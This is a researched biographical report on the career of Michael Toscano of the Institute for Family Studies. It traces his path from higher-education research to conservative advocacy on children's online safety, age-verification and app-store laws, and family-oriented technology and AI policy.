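# Michael Toscano: career and path to technology and AI policy

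## What did Michael Toscano do before 2019, and what led to the interest in technology?

Michael Toscano is an American writer on family and technology policy. He is a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that does research and policy work on marriage and family. He also directs its Family First Technology Initiative, which studies how new technologies affect families and drafts model policies. From 2019 to 2025 he was the institute's executive director. Before that he spent two decades in New York, where he studied and held jobs that weren't about technology, doing research on higher education and raising money for a think tank and a college.

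### Education and early posts

Toscano graduated in 2008 from The King's College, a Christian liberal arts college in New York City, with a bachelor's degree in politics, philosophy and economics. He enrolled there after failing out of film school, as he later wrote in *Recovering Our Memory*, an early 2024 essay for First Things, a journal of religion and public life. His teachers drew on the methods of Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who trained students to read old books slowly and closely. In his first year alone, Toscano studied Plato and Aristotle, the Church Fathers, Machiavelli, Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, both sides of the argument over the American constitution, and Nietzsche. He credits the college with making him a lifelong reader, and the effect of screens on readers later became one of his main themes.

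Toscano also has a connection through King's to Peter Wood, an anthropologist who was the college's provost and went on to lead the National Association of Scholars (NAS). The NAS is a conservative membership group for academics, founded in 1987 and best known for opposing racial preferences in college admissions. Toscano worked there first as a research fellow and then as director of research projects.

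After the NAS, he moved into fundraising at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, as development officer for policy initiatives. According to *Introducing Our New Executive Director*, the Institute for Family Studies' notice of his appointment, he oversaw fundraising for general operations there and supported social science projects and research fellows, with a portfolio of several million dollars a year. He then returned to King's as director of development for foundations, with a seat in the president's cabinet. He also started programmes there on criminal justice reform and on faith and finance, set up a series of liberal arts symposia, and worked on events with outside groups such as the Russell Kirk Center. The notice is an employer's welcome and has the tone of one, but it is specific about posts and titles. It describes a very long report on a small college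 in Maine as his "signal achievement" at the NAS.

### *What Does Bowdoin Teach?*

The study of Bowdoin College, in Brunswick, Maine, one of the most selective liberal arts colleges in the United States, grew out of a golf game. In the summer of 2010, Bowdoin's president, Barry Mills, played against Thomas Klingenstein, a New York money manager who sat on the NAS board and chaired the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Mills told the story in his convocation address that September without naming Klingenstein. He said his opponent had interrupted his backswing to call Bowdoin a ridiculous liberal school, then complained about its "misplaced and misguided diversity efforts".

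Klingenstein recognised himself and disputed the account, which he felt painted him as a racist. Jenna Russell reported in the Press Herald that he published a reply, and that when students invited him to campus in 2011, he brought Wood along. Wood told Russell that the in-depth study, which took eighteen months and cost more than $100,000, was his own idea and that Klingenstein agreed to pay for it. The Bowdoin Orient, the student newspaper, instead described the National Association of Scholars (NAS) as acting at Klingenstein's behest. Wood's explanations for choosing Bowdoin don't quite match either. In the report's preface, he attributes the choice to happenstance, meaning the golf game. In the NAS press release of the same day, *Conformity, Partisanship Dominate Elite College, Say Scholars* (2013), he says the NAS picked Bowdoin for its outstanding reputation.

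The Orient called Toscano the study's "primary researcher" and reported on his visit to speak with professors and students. The press release names Wood as principal author, and Wood alone signed the forty-page preface, the source of much of what newspapers and talk radio quoted. Toscano shares credit for the body of the report and its conclusion, so those are the parts to read for his views.

Wood and Toscano (2013) based *What Does Bowdoin Teach?* mostly on documents: course catalogues, presidential speeches, minutes of faculty and student government meetings, the college's self-studies for its accreditor, files in the college archive, and years of the Orient. Wood complained of cancelled interviews and curt replies. Mills had told the faculty that the college did not endorse the study but that they were free to talk to whomever they liked. Wood maintained that relying on documents made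 the report stronger.

Wood and Toscano begin their argument with Bowdoin's decision in 1969 to abolish its general education requirements, the courses every student had to take regardless of main subject. They argue that this made the student a consumer with complete freedom of choice, and that the college had given up the authority to say what an educated person should know. Hiring made matters worse, because Bowdoin replaced retiring generalists with research specialists, who taught their specialities. Between 1964 and 2010 enrolment nearly doubled while the number of courses quadrupled. Survey courses, which cover a whole field in outline, fell from 14 per cent of the offerings in 1964 to 1.6 per cent in the autumn of 2011. Faculty advisers were supposed to help students choose, but the college's own reviews in 1996 and 2006 found the advising poor. Students spent about seventeen hours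 a week studying outside class, according to an unpublished paper by a Bowdoin professor.

Wood and Toscano also criticize Bowdoin's politics, writing that the college professes to teach critical thinking yet treats diversity, sustainability and the social construction of gender as settled doctrine on which no real debate takes place. In their summary, politics is "enthroned at Bowdoin where Reason once reigned". They end with a list of what the college does not teach, including intellectual modesty, English composition, the American Revolution, wisdom and culture. In his preface, Wood counts perhaps four or five conservatives among some 182 full-time faculty and makes the only recommendation, that Bowdoin set up a commission to study liberal bias.

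The praise that IFS later quoted came from Harvey Mansfield, a professor of government at Harvard. In *The Higher Education Scandal*, published in the Claremont Review of Books, he called the study "the first of its kind and probably destined to be the best". He was most impressed by its account of the curriculum, in which no course counts as more important than any other. His one reservation was that the study perhaps made too much of the statements of Mills, whom he knew and thought a good man. Mansfield is a considerable scholar, but his praise came from within the same circle as the study. Klingenstein chaired the institute that publishes the Review and had originally used the journal to answer Mills.

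The college was furious. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Mills (2013) called the report "mean-spirited and personal" and concentrated on its claims about American history. He conceded that history majors did not have to take a course in the subject, but said that every history major who graduated the year before had taken at least one, as had 98 per cent of the current year's. He also listed seven relevant courses running that year. Wood answered that the list only confirmed the college's preference for the history of groups over political, military and intellectual history, which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of "War and Society" and "The Civil War Era". Both sides were right on the narrow point, since Bowdoin had no requirement but its students took the courses anyway. How much the missing requirement matters depends on whether one thinks a college should require particular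 courses at all.

In *A Failed Attack on Bowdoin by the NAS* (Academe Blog, 2013), John K. Wilson called the NAS Klingenstein's "hired mercenaries" and accused it of a double standard. He wrote that the NAS scolded Bowdoin for refusing to tell students what to study or how to behave, then scolded it for taking positions on climate and gay marriage. He found no evidence of discrimination against conservatives in the report's hundreds of pages, and pointed out that Wood and Toscano had not tried to survey or interview students about what they learned in class. A contributor to the Orient similarly objected that the two had not broadly reviewed syllabuses, reading lists or assignments.

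That objection about method is the most serious, because the question in the report's title is what a college teaches. Documents are good evidence for the claims about requirements, course counts and failures of advising, and the faculty's own minutes often recorded the same complaints. They are much weaker evidence for what happens in a classroom, and the charge of closed-mindedness depends heavily on that. Wood and Toscano admit that one college cannot prove a national pattern, and leave readers to judge whether Bowdoin is typical.

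Criticism came from the right as well. In *Encompassing Bowdoin*, Wood quotes Samuel Goldman of *The American Conservative*, who found the study "rhetorically provocative, intellectually shallow" and unsympathetic to reasonable concerns about inclusion. Wood replied that Goldman had addressed little beyond the foreword, by the former education secretary William Bennett. Peter Lawler, on a First Things blog, thought the real problem was that Bowdoin left its students to fend for themselves, and Wood said the report made the same point. Patrick Rael, a Bowdoin historian, argued in the Orient that there had never been a time when scholarship was free of politics, and that leaving women and black Americans out of the national story had been political too. Wood denied that the report assumed such a time had existed. Some readers on campus were less hostile, including a student contributor who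 thought few would dispute the liberal bias and regretted the shortage of survey courses.

The report is relevant mostly as a contrast to Toscano's later interest in technology, because none of its chapters or sections deals with phones, social media or the internet. Wood and Toscano blamed the state of the college on institutional choices and ideology.

### Front Porch Republic

Front Porch Republic is an online magazine of localism, the view that economic, political and cultural life should stay at the scale of particular places and communities. Places Journal's *The Ends of Liberalism* records that Patrick Deneen, who wrote *Why Liberalism Failed*, co-founded it in 2009. Its writers were reacting to the 2008 financial crisis and to a response that they thought concentrated power further in large companies and the state. Front Porch Republic's *Purpose and History* lists their shared vocabulary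 as "scale, place, self-government, sustainability, limits, and variety". The magazine has held annual conferences since 2011, published books since 2014 and printed a journal, *Local Culture*, since 2019. Jeffrey Bilbro, who edits its web essays, restated its purpose in December 2025 in Front Porch Republic's *The State of the Porch*. Borrowing from the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, he divides people who wish to live as creatures from those who wish to live as machines, and he counts "machine friends" among the absurd uses of AI.

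Toscano has no documented role at the magazine. There is no record of an author page or signed essay there under his name, and the IFS appointment notice, which describes his earlier posts and collaborations in some detail, does not mention the magazine.

### The First Things essays

Toscano worked out his views on technology in the magazine First Things. The earliest piece on his author page there is a review of *Miyazakiworld*, Susan Napier's book about the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. The review opens with a documentary scene in which Miyazaki meets a group of young artificial intelligence programmers. It gives Miyazaki's age as seventy-eight, which dates it to 2019, the year Toscano left New York. Because the review is about an animator, its opening scene is only slight evidence that Toscano was interested in AI, and it doesn't show that he was interested in regulating it.

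Toscano next wrote an essay on work, *Workism Isn't Working*, for First Things. An extract in The Catholic Thing, dated 26 January 2022, establishes when it appeared. Toscano takes the word "workism" from Derek Thompson, who coined it in *The Atlantic* in 2019 for treating one's job as a religion. He argues that elites live this way and then impose it on everyone below them. During the pandemic lockdowns, "reopening the economy" became shorthand for a return to normal life, and officials ruled leisure inessential.

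Toscano relies on the philosophy of Josef Pieper, a German Catholic who warned in 1947 that work was taking over the rest of life. Pieper saw leisure as a way of receiving life as a gift, and worship, which has no practical use, as its highest form. Toscano also cites an IFS report by Laurie DeRose and Lyman Stone, who used survey answers from 127,358 people in seventy-nine countries. Women who valued work over family had fewer children than women who put family first or valued both highly. People strongly attached to work also had fewer children than people who cared little for either work or family. Toscano concludes that devotion to work is "more effective in depressing fertility" than indifference to family. The survey association alone cannot establish that causal claim, since people who expect to have few children may devote themselves to work for that reason. Toscano recommends expanding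 the child tax credit and rejecting universal pre-kindergarten, which he thinks would tie parents more tightly to the labour market.

Technology hardly figures in that essay, but in it Toscano looks at a change that people present as natural or helpful and asks which class gains from it. In the next essay, he asks the same question about Silicon Valley, drawing on the work of Neil Postman, the American media critic who wrote *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) and *Technopoly* (1992).

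Toscano's essay *Ensnared in the Web* appeared in the May 2022 print edition of First Things, according to *Michael Toscano on Neil Postman* (2022), the magazine's notice for a podcast on the essay with its editor, R. R. Reno. The essay begins on a late-night L train to Brooklyn "about ten years ago", when Toscano looked up from his book and saw about a dozen young passengers hunched over their phones, scrolling. He calls the passengers "controlled" and rejects the word "addiction", because the companies had designed the effect with the help of psychologists and neurologists.

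Toscano first takes from Postman the idea that new technologies create winners and losers, so anyone told that a technology is inevitable should ask for whom it is progress. Toscano answers that those who surveil are strong, those under surveillance are weak, and teenagers are the weakest of all.

Toscano also takes a history of information from Postman, who argued that Samuel Morse's telegraph created messages detached from any person or place. People in Topeka could now learn of a fire in New York that they could do nothing about. People trained by sermons and books to follow a long argument had to adapt to a stream of unrelated facts, and schools, churches and families lost the power to filter it. Postman even wrote that a family unable to control its children's information environment is "barely a family at all", a claim that connects Toscano's new subject, technology, to his employer's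 work on families.

The essay also returns to Toscano's earlier subject, the university. He writes that other conservatives of the 1980s blamed its decline on the politics of multiculturalism or on curricular incoherence, while Postman thought the cause "was largely technological". The Bowdoin report had offered the first two explanations at length. Toscano neither mentions the report in the essay nor withdraws its claims, but by 2022 he was recommending a different kind of explanation.

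Postman feared that nothing would bring order to the flood of information, but Toscano argues that companies did, by learning to use it to collect information about the people searching it. He borrows the image of a one-way mirror from Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He then goes further and accuses the companies of steering voters, throttling conservative opinion and shutting down accounts in coordination with federal officials. He states these claims as facts and offers little evidence for them in the essay. He calls the step from phones that absorb people's attention to political control a "logical extension", but it needs an argument that he does not supply. He ends by quoting Postman's view that a conservative should "control the fury of technology", and calls for taming the large companies and watching the technologies still to come.

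In *Recovering Our Memory*, from early 2024, Toscano describes reading *Treasure Island* over Christmas and feeling the pull of unanswered email. He argues that books trained people to read patiently through many pages to grasp a whole, while phones train them to react to images. The result is what Postman called a "peek-a-boo world," in which events appear and vanish before anyone can act on them or needs to remember them. In his view, schools and governments now spend heavily to produce children who cannot read at length. This time he recommends a home full of books and does not call for legislation.

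These essays are also the main evidence for how Toscano became interested in technology, and he wrote all of them after leaving New York. The train scene dates from about 2012, when the Bowdoin study was under way, but he published it in 2022. In the 2024 essay, he describes being wary as soon as Apple products became a fashion accessory in Brooklyn and Twitter caught on in Manhattan. In a third account, online by January 2025, he begins by calling himself a crank whom events have vindicated, then recalls watching phones and social media change early adopters between 1999 and 2019. The three accounts are consistent with one another, but they all rely on his memory, shaped by his later beliefs, and no writing of his from before 2019 is on record to check them against.

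The same caution applies to the writers who influenced him. Postman's influence is easy to see, since the 2022 essay is largely an exposition of Postman's books. The evidence for the influence of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who held that a medium matters more than its messages, is Toscano's own statement in the third account, where he names McLuhan and Postman as the writers who convinced him. The essays of 2022 and 2024 do not mention McLuhan.

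## What did Toscano do as executive director of the Institute for Family Studies?

Toscano became executive director in early 2019, succeeding the president, Richard Brake. The Institute for Family Studies announced that he would move to Charlottesville that February. He held the post until 2025, when he moved to the technology initiative he now directs.

Toscano ran a small organisation. In 2024 the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) had seven employees and about $1.66 million in revenue, nearly all of it donations, according to tax data on Siviq, a site that profiles American nonprofits. Toscano was the only paid officer. In its accounts, IFS charged about two-fifths of his salary to management, slightly less to programmes and a fifth to fundraising, a field he had worked in before. In his 2024 staff biography, IFS credits him with more than doubling the annual budget and quadrupling research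 output, but gives no starting figures for either. Spending rose by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

In 2024, IFS spent $212,871, about 15 per cent of its total spending, on a technology programme it called "Electronic Opioids". IFS used the money to produce a national survey, three research briefs, five seminars on social media policy and a brief to the Supreme Court.

### The Richmond meeting

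Toscano traces this work to his first year in the post. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview that IFS published, he told Bullivant that he and Brad Wilcox, the institute's founder, held an event with several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia, in 2019. The mothers told them "in no uncertain terms" that the biggest threat to their families was their children's "electronic addiction".

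He gave a slightly different version in June 2024, in the National Catholic Register's *‘The Whole World Is Waking Up’*. He recalled that 10 or 12 mothers surrounded the speakers after he gave a talk in Virginia about teaching children to respect and want marriage. The mothers agreed with the message, but one had a son with a pornography problem and another had a daughter who was becoming depressed because of Instagram. The two versions are consistent if these women were part of a larger audience. Both are his own recollections from at least five years later.

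Toscano later adopted the mothers' word, "addiction". He had rejected it in his 2022 essay on smartphones as too kind to the companies, but in 2024 he told the Register that pornography sites have no free speech right "to addict children".

### The 2022 brief and the Utah law

In August 2022, IFS and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a religious conservative think tank in Washington, published *Protecting Teens from Big Tech*, a set of proposals for state legislatures (Morell, Candeub and colleagues, 2022). It was written by Clare Morell, a policy analyst at EPPC; Adam Candeub, a law professor at Michigan State University who had served in the first Trump administration; the psychologist Jean Twenge; and Wilcox. Toscano was not an author, but the acknowledgements thank him for "guidance and direction" and for facilitating the brief's production. IFS also named him as the contact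 on its launch notice (Institute for Family Studies, 2022), so he appears to have managed the project.

Their central idea was to treat a social media account as a contract. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts the collection of data from young children, and platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13. They are liable only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is too young, so they have little reason to check. States can't change that law, but contract law is mostly left to the states, and anyone who opens an account enters a binding contract by accepting the terms of service. A state could therefore forbid platforms to offer accounts to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. A severe enough penalty would force platforms to check users' ages, since they could not otherwise know whose parents to ask.

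Morell and colleagues also proposed age verification, full parental access to the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds and an overnight shutdown for minors, for example from 10:30 pm to 6:30 am. They wanted parents to be able to sue for damages fixed in advance, because the harm from a single violation is hard to prove. They admitted that the consent rule would be "quite controversial".

They argued for action on the grounds of teenage mental health, citing a finding that depression is twice as common among teenagers who use social media for at least five hours a day as among those who don't use it at all. That finding is only a correlation, and they relied on a handful of random-assignment experiments as evidence of causation.

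Utah acted first, and Bloomberg Law's *Teen Online Curbs Give Family Values Groups Some Unlikely Wins* (2024) gives the fullest independent account. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican who had just set up a state office for families, followed Wilcox on X. Within weeks of the brief, Cox called for laws to give parents more control, and he invited Wilcox to speak at a summit in January 2023. Lawmakers and the head of the families office then developed two bills, which Cox signed that March with Wilcox present. One required age verification, parental permission, parental supervision of accounts and an overnight shutdown, all ideas from the brief. The other allowed private lawsuits over harm to minors and regulated addictive design. Cox told the reporter that Wilcox and IFS had "offered valuable input", and that the legislation also drew on the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and other researchers.

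So the brief's proposals became law in Utah mainly through Wilcox. Toscano told Bloomberg Law that he had "no idea whatsoever" the proposals would gain traction. He defended Utah's law in *Protecting Kids Online*, an Institute for Family Studies essay, and compared it to the school choice movement. Libertarians had called the law state overreach, and he answered that such laws give power back to families and civil society.

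### The court challenges and the model bill

Arkansas passed a similar law in 2023, requiring age verification and parental consent. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued. That August a federal judge blocked the law as too broad, too vague and likely to infringe the free speech of children and adults.

That October, Toscano, Candeub and Morell published a model bill they had written to survive the objections that defeated the Arkansas law. *Protecting Kids Online* (Candeub, Morell and Toscano 2023) summarizes the bill, which takes its definition of a social media platform from a Texas law because that definition doesn't depend on what users post. Platforms must verify age by one of several listed methods, obtain a parent's consent for anyone under 18 and delete identifying documents within seven days. State prosecutors and parents can both enforce the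 bill, with presumed damages of $10,000 per violation. The three also pointed out that a law is much harder to challenge before it takes effect if only parents can sue under it. A federal court had just dismissed a suit against Utah's pornography law on that ground.

Candeub and colleagues answer the free speech objection by saying that these are contract laws. States already require a parent's consent for liability waivers and for tattoos, which are also expressive. The three also cite Justice Clarence Thomas's view that free speech, as originally understood, includes no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. One justice's view doesn't bind the lower courts, though. It is also hard to present the bill as being only about contracts when they justify controlling teenagers' access to social media by the harm it does as "a form of communication".

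Opponents also worry about privacy, because platforms would have to check everyone's age to identify minors. Candeub and colleagues reply that a third party can do the check, or that a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can show in under a minute that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. This technique would answer much of the objection if platforms used it, but the bill lets them choose among methods. Some of those methods involve handing over documents, which is why the bill includes the seven-day deletion rule.

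Another objection is that some parents are abusive. Jessica Christensen, who fled a polygamous group at 15, joined a suit against Utah's 2023 laws, arguing that they would cut off teenagers in abusive homes from information and help. "Not all kids are raised by safe parents," she told Bloomberg Law. Candeub and colleagues rank a parent's right to raise a child above the child's "questionable and limited" speech rights, but this does not answer her objection. Utah's legislators responded to some of these objections in 2024, when they replaced the 2023 laws before they took effect and gave minors more say over their parents' involvement.

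The courts have mostly sided with the challengers. By October 2024, NetChoice had filed seven suits, and federal judges had paused age-based restrictions in six states. One of Utah's two replacement laws was among those paused, while the other, which lets families sue over harm from algorithmic feeds, took effect that month. Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker (2025), who favour regulation, complained in *Regulating Social Media Through Family Law* that courts "strike down every attempt to intervene". In March 2026, the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026), a Republican sponsor of federal legislation, wrote that most state laws on children's online safety "have been blocked in court".

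Users can get around a social media law even after it takes effect. When Florida's restrictions began in January 2025, demand there for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by 1,150 per cent, according to *Social media age verification laws in the United States*, an online list of the laws.

### Age verification for pornography sites

The pornography laws have done much better in court. They require sites with a substantial amount of adult material, usually a third or more of their content, to verify that every visitor is an adult, typically by checking a government ID. Sites that don't comply face fines or lawsuits from parents.

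Morell and colleagues had recommended such laws in 2022 while conceding that they were unconstitutional under the precedents of the time. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court had ruled against a federal age-check law because filters were more effective and burdened speech less. Morell's group thought that smartphones had made this reasoning obsolete and that a state law could give the Court a reason to reconsider. Candeub and Morell developed the idea with Hayden Parsons in *Four Legislative Proposals for States to Protect Children from Online Obscenity*, and Morell published a model bill through EPPC. Toscano built the coalition and argued for the laws in the press.

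Sources disagree about how closely the states followed IFS and EPPC. The Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws*, from the Christian group Focus on the Family, describes most of the bills as following a 2022 template from the two groups, including the one-third threshold. But the pornography section of the 2022 brief doesn't include that threshold. The Register instead reports that Louisiana passed the first law, in 2022, and that many states copied it. Another conservative group, the American Principles Project, also claims a role in Texas. Its leader, Terry Schilling, told Fox News that his coalition had been at work for several years and called Texas "the crown jewel for us". *Who's Behind Age Verification Legislation?*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, says it is difficult to name a single source.

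The Free Speech Coalition challenged the Texas law, and on 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Thomas wrote for the majority that nobody has a First Amendment right to access material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age. Wilcox filed the IFS-linked brief with Twenge, Haidt, Jason Carroll and Brian Willoughby. Toscano did not sign it, but he called the ruling "a total vindication of our work".

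That is fair for pornography sites. It is less clear that *Paxton* justifies upholding the social media laws, because the ruling depends on a state's traditional power to keep obscene material from children, and most of what teenagers see on Instagram isn't obscene. Candeub and colleagues had themselves stressed that social media laws, unlike pornography laws, don't target a type of content.

The Free Speech Coalition told the Register that minors would get round age checks with VPNs or turn to shadier foreign sites. The digital rights group EFF argued in March 2026 that the groups behind the Texas law ultimately want age checks on anything that discusses sexuality, gender or abortion, and that this would hurt young LGBTQ people who can't find information elsewhere. Toscano replied that the industry cares about "time on the platform", not children's rights. On privacy, he said that verification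 companies now erase a user's data as soon as they have confirmed the user's age.

### App store accountability

Toscano's clearest contribution as a policy writer concerns phones. In *Making Smartphones and App Stores Safe for Kids*, published in November, Morell and Toscano (2023) argued that lawmakers had regulated websites but ignored the devices children use to reach them. Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30 per cent on app sales, so they earn less if they police their stores strictly. A corner shop has to check a customer's age before selling cigarettes, but app stores had no comparable duty. Apple already verified identities for its credit card, so it had the means to check ages. Morell and Toscano thanked Melissa McKay, a mother and campaigner, for inspiring many of the ideas.

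They asked states to require age verification on the device, filters switched on by default for minors, and a way for families to sue. The bill that Utah passed in March 2025 instead made app stores verify ages and obtain a parent's permission for every download and purchase by a minor, including in-app purchases. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah's App Store Accountability Act*, by Toscano and his colleague Jared Hayden, describes the bill as "based on research" from the institute. That is true of the general approach, but the three requests to states did not include parental consent for each download.

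Thayer (2025) notes that his organisation, the Digital Progress Institute, also helped design the act, and the Daily Citizen's *Proposed ‘App Store Accountability’ Act Would Force Apps and App Stores* traces the federal version to a model bill from the Digital Childhood Alliance, which McKay chairs. Toscano and Hayden both testified to legislative committees in support of the Utah bill, and Toscano wrote an op-ed, *App Stores Are Exploiting Our Children*, with McKay, Todd Weiler (the bill's sponsor) and the campaigner Dawn Hawkins. Toscano also backed the federal Kids Online Safety Act in a statement that the Office of Sen. Blackburn published. He and Morell then argued in *The Kids Online Safety Act Was a Good Start* that Congress should regulate app stores too.

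The R Street Institute's *No, conscripting the app stores doesn’t solve the problems with age verification* predicts that this approach is "just as doomed" as the earlier ones, for practical and constitutional reasons. Toscano and Hayden reply that the act restricts no content and only governs how app developers make contracts with minors. They add that Apple and Google already let parents approve downloads through family accounts. This practical point is stronger than the legal one, which repeats the contract argument that had already fared badly in the social media cases.

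### IFS's claims of influence

In the interview with Bullivant, Toscano says IFS contributed to "several dozen laws". On its page for the Family First Technology Initiative, the institute claims "more than a dozen". The Register counted 19 states with pornography laws in June 2024, and Bloomberg Law counted at least nine that had adopted versions of the social media proposals. That makes about 28 laws by late 2024, and later laws would add to that. "Several dozen" is possible only if IFS takes some credit for nearly every pornography law in the country, including those copied from Louisiana's.

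The institute also quotes Bloomberg as reporting that its social media recommendations "have been adopted in at least nine states". The reporter, Brenna Goth, wrote that "iterations of" the recommendations had been adopted, but the institute dropped those two words. The institute's page also leaves out the court rulings against the laws, which Goth's article covers.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave its Innovation Prize to nine winners in 2024, and IFS and EPPC shared one award of $100,000, The Daily Signal reported. Bloomberg Law's figure of $50,000 each is consistent with an even split. Toscano's speaker biography for a June 2025 event at the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, presents the prize as recognition of his own efforts, but The Daily Signal describes it as money for the two organisations to advocate for age-verification laws. Heritage is also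 an ally whose staff later worked with Toscano against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so the prize is better evidence of his standing in the conservative movement than of his effect on legislation.

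## What is the Family First Technology Initiative, and with whom does Toscano work?

The Family First Technology Initiative began while Toscano was still running the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), and since April 2025 it has been his main job there. On the initiative's page, IFS promises several years of original reports and model policies, and lists artificial intelligence among the technologies it will study.

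### Launch, funding and staff

The initiative was probably running by late 2024, though the page gives no launch date. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) has an *Interview* page that appears to run from newest to oldest. The piece in which Toscano introduces the initiative is listed below one about stepfamilies during the holidays, which is below the April 2025 interview with his successor. IFS was already funding technology work in 2024 under the name "Electronic Opioids", so the initiative seems to be mostly a continuation of existing work.

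IFS names no funder on the page. The only outside money it connects with the initiative there is the prize from the Heritage Foundation.

For a while Toscano held both posts. The Institute for Family Studies' press release of 29 January 2025, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), lists him as executive director and as director of the initiative. On 7 April, the institute's *IFS Appoints New Executive Director, Carter Skeel* (2025) named his successor and announced that Toscano was stepping down "to focus exclusively" on technology. By June, the FTC's *The Attention Economy Panelist Bios* listed him as the former executive director. Toscano later thanked the board, in his interview with Bullivant, for "supporting my move", which suggests that he wanted the change.

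The April release credits him with increasing charitable giving by 300 per cent over six years and expanding the staff from four to 12. Tax data show seven employees in 2024, so the 12 probably include recent hires or people who weren't on the payroll. Skeel came from First Things, where he led the business side and helped raise annual donations from about $2.3 million to $3.2 million. He told ElHage, in *5 Questions With Family Studies*, that IFS should be a "$10 million plus organization", about six times its 2024 revenue.

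The initiative is small. Only Toscano and Daniel Cochrane have it in their titles on the Institute for Family Studies' 2026 staff list, *Our People*. Jared Hayden, who testified with Toscano for Utah's app store law, is listed as a policy analyst, but he works on technology and regularly writes with Toscano. Ken Burchfiel, a research fellow, worked with Hayden and Toscano on a poll about AI in schools, published in September as *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel, 2026).

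Cochrane joined in the first half of 2026 as a senior fellow for AI and data governance. He had been a senior research associate at the Heritage Foundation's Center for Technology and the Human Person. In a *5 Questions With Family Studies* interview with Toscano, he described two tasks: aligning the AI systems used in homes, schools and workplaces with the interests of the people there, and letting communities decide when and how companies collect their data.

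Cochrane (2026), in *Building a Family-first Digital Economy*, treats nearly all the data behind AI as a "co-produced good", because anyone who shares a photo of a child or writes to a friend also reveals something about other people. He asks Congress and the states to create a right of digital association, so that families and communities could bargain over their data collectively. This goes further than the early 2025 proposal by Toscano and his co-authors, who wanted each citizen to own his or her data. Individual ownership is simpler to write into law, but it is poorly suited to information that belongs to several people at once.

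### *A Future for the Family*

That earlier proposal comes from *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that offered conservatives ten principles for governing technology. First Things published it on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. Toscano led the drafting committee. The other authors were Morell; Brad Littlejohn, then Morell's colleague at EPPC; Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation; and Emma Waters, a researcher at Heritage. Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing* describes the text as the mission statement of a wider project, which IFS, EPPC, Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation sponsored.

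Toscano and his co-authors begin by warning that new technology may make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary". They blame this on people having built technology for "military, bureaucratic, and corporate" purposes without considering families. As a result, they argue, technology has weakened parents' authority, turned children's data and relationships into commodities, and helped companies offshore the jobs that once supported marriage among poor and working-class people. They want conservatives to support innovation but admit that "the market has failed" to produce technology that helps families.

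Toscano expanded on this history when he spoke to Bullivant later that year. Citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, he said that every technology underlying the smartphone came out of defence and intelligence contracts. The government then opened the internet to private companies and protected them with Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. This history helps his case by undercutting the idea that regulation would interfere with a free market. If the state paid for these technologies and wrote the rules that made them profitable, it has some say in how they develop.

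It is less clear that technology built for soldiers must be bad for families. GPS began as a military system, but in June 2025 Toscano put it first in a list of things people value in a smartphone. The harm he describes comes more from the business model that companies later adopted than from the military origins of the parts.

As an alternative, the authors propose a "re-functionalized household", one with an economic role of its own. They would remove restrictions on producing things at home, rewrite labour and tax law to favour flexible work, and protect the home from "managerial overreach". They would also favour tools that raise workers' skills over tools that replace workers, and pay for retraining in the industries that automation hits hardest, especially those whose workers are more likely to marry. *Technology for the American Family* (Askonas and Toscano, 2025), an essay in the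 winter issue of the quarterly National Affairs, makes a related case that conservatives need a general theory of how technological change affects the family.

Several of the principles concern the body. The authors oppose radical life extension and assisted dying, and want medicine to support natural conception and pregnancy instead of treating women as "organs for rent". They also want protection from violent pornography, deepfakes, sex robots and AI sexual companions. They would put physical books and the "mechanical arts" at the centre of children's classrooms in place of screens, and encourage free play. They would also encourage devices that offer only useful tools, and make sure that nobody needs a smartphone to take part in ordinary life, but they don't propose to ban smartphones.

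Other principles concern who controls technology. Besides giving people ownership of their data, the authors want to keep household appliances from becoming surveillance devices and require platforms to give users choices about the algorithms behind their feeds. They support open-source software and right-to-repair laws, which let owners fix what they buy, because both make people less dependent on "distant power centers". They oppose the "EV mandate", their name for rules pushing drivers into electric cars, for the same reason. The last principle is to pursue ambitious public projects, including crewed spaceflight and the rewilding of parts of the American West, and to end subsidies for lab-grown meat.

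The preference for local control is the closest Toscano's published policy work comes to localism. One of the signatories, Patrick Deneen, co-founded Front Porch Republic. His signature connects Toscano to the magazine's circle, but it doesn't show that Toscano ever worked with the magazine.

Most of the 28 signatories were professors, editors and think tank staff, among them the legal philosopher Robert P. George, the economist Oren Cass and Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute. The only serving politician was Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, who had signed the state's social media laws. He was not on the list in the January press release but appears in the version IFS issued in February. The list shows how widely the idea had spread among conservative intellectuals, but it is weaker evidence of independent support because signatories Kevin Roberts and Ryan Anderson run two of the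 sponsoring organisations, Brad Wilcox founded a third, and R. R. Reno edits the magazine that published the statement.

In the January release, the Institute for Family Studies presented the statement as a basis for cooperation between family conservatives and the "tech right", the Silicon Valley supporters who had helped elect Trump, but nobody signed it as a technology executive. Toscano argued to them that "a future with weak families is no future at all". Roberts was blunter in the announcement from the Heritage Foundation (2025), which he described as a reminder to "Silicon Valley and the Washington Swamp" that technology should serve the common good.

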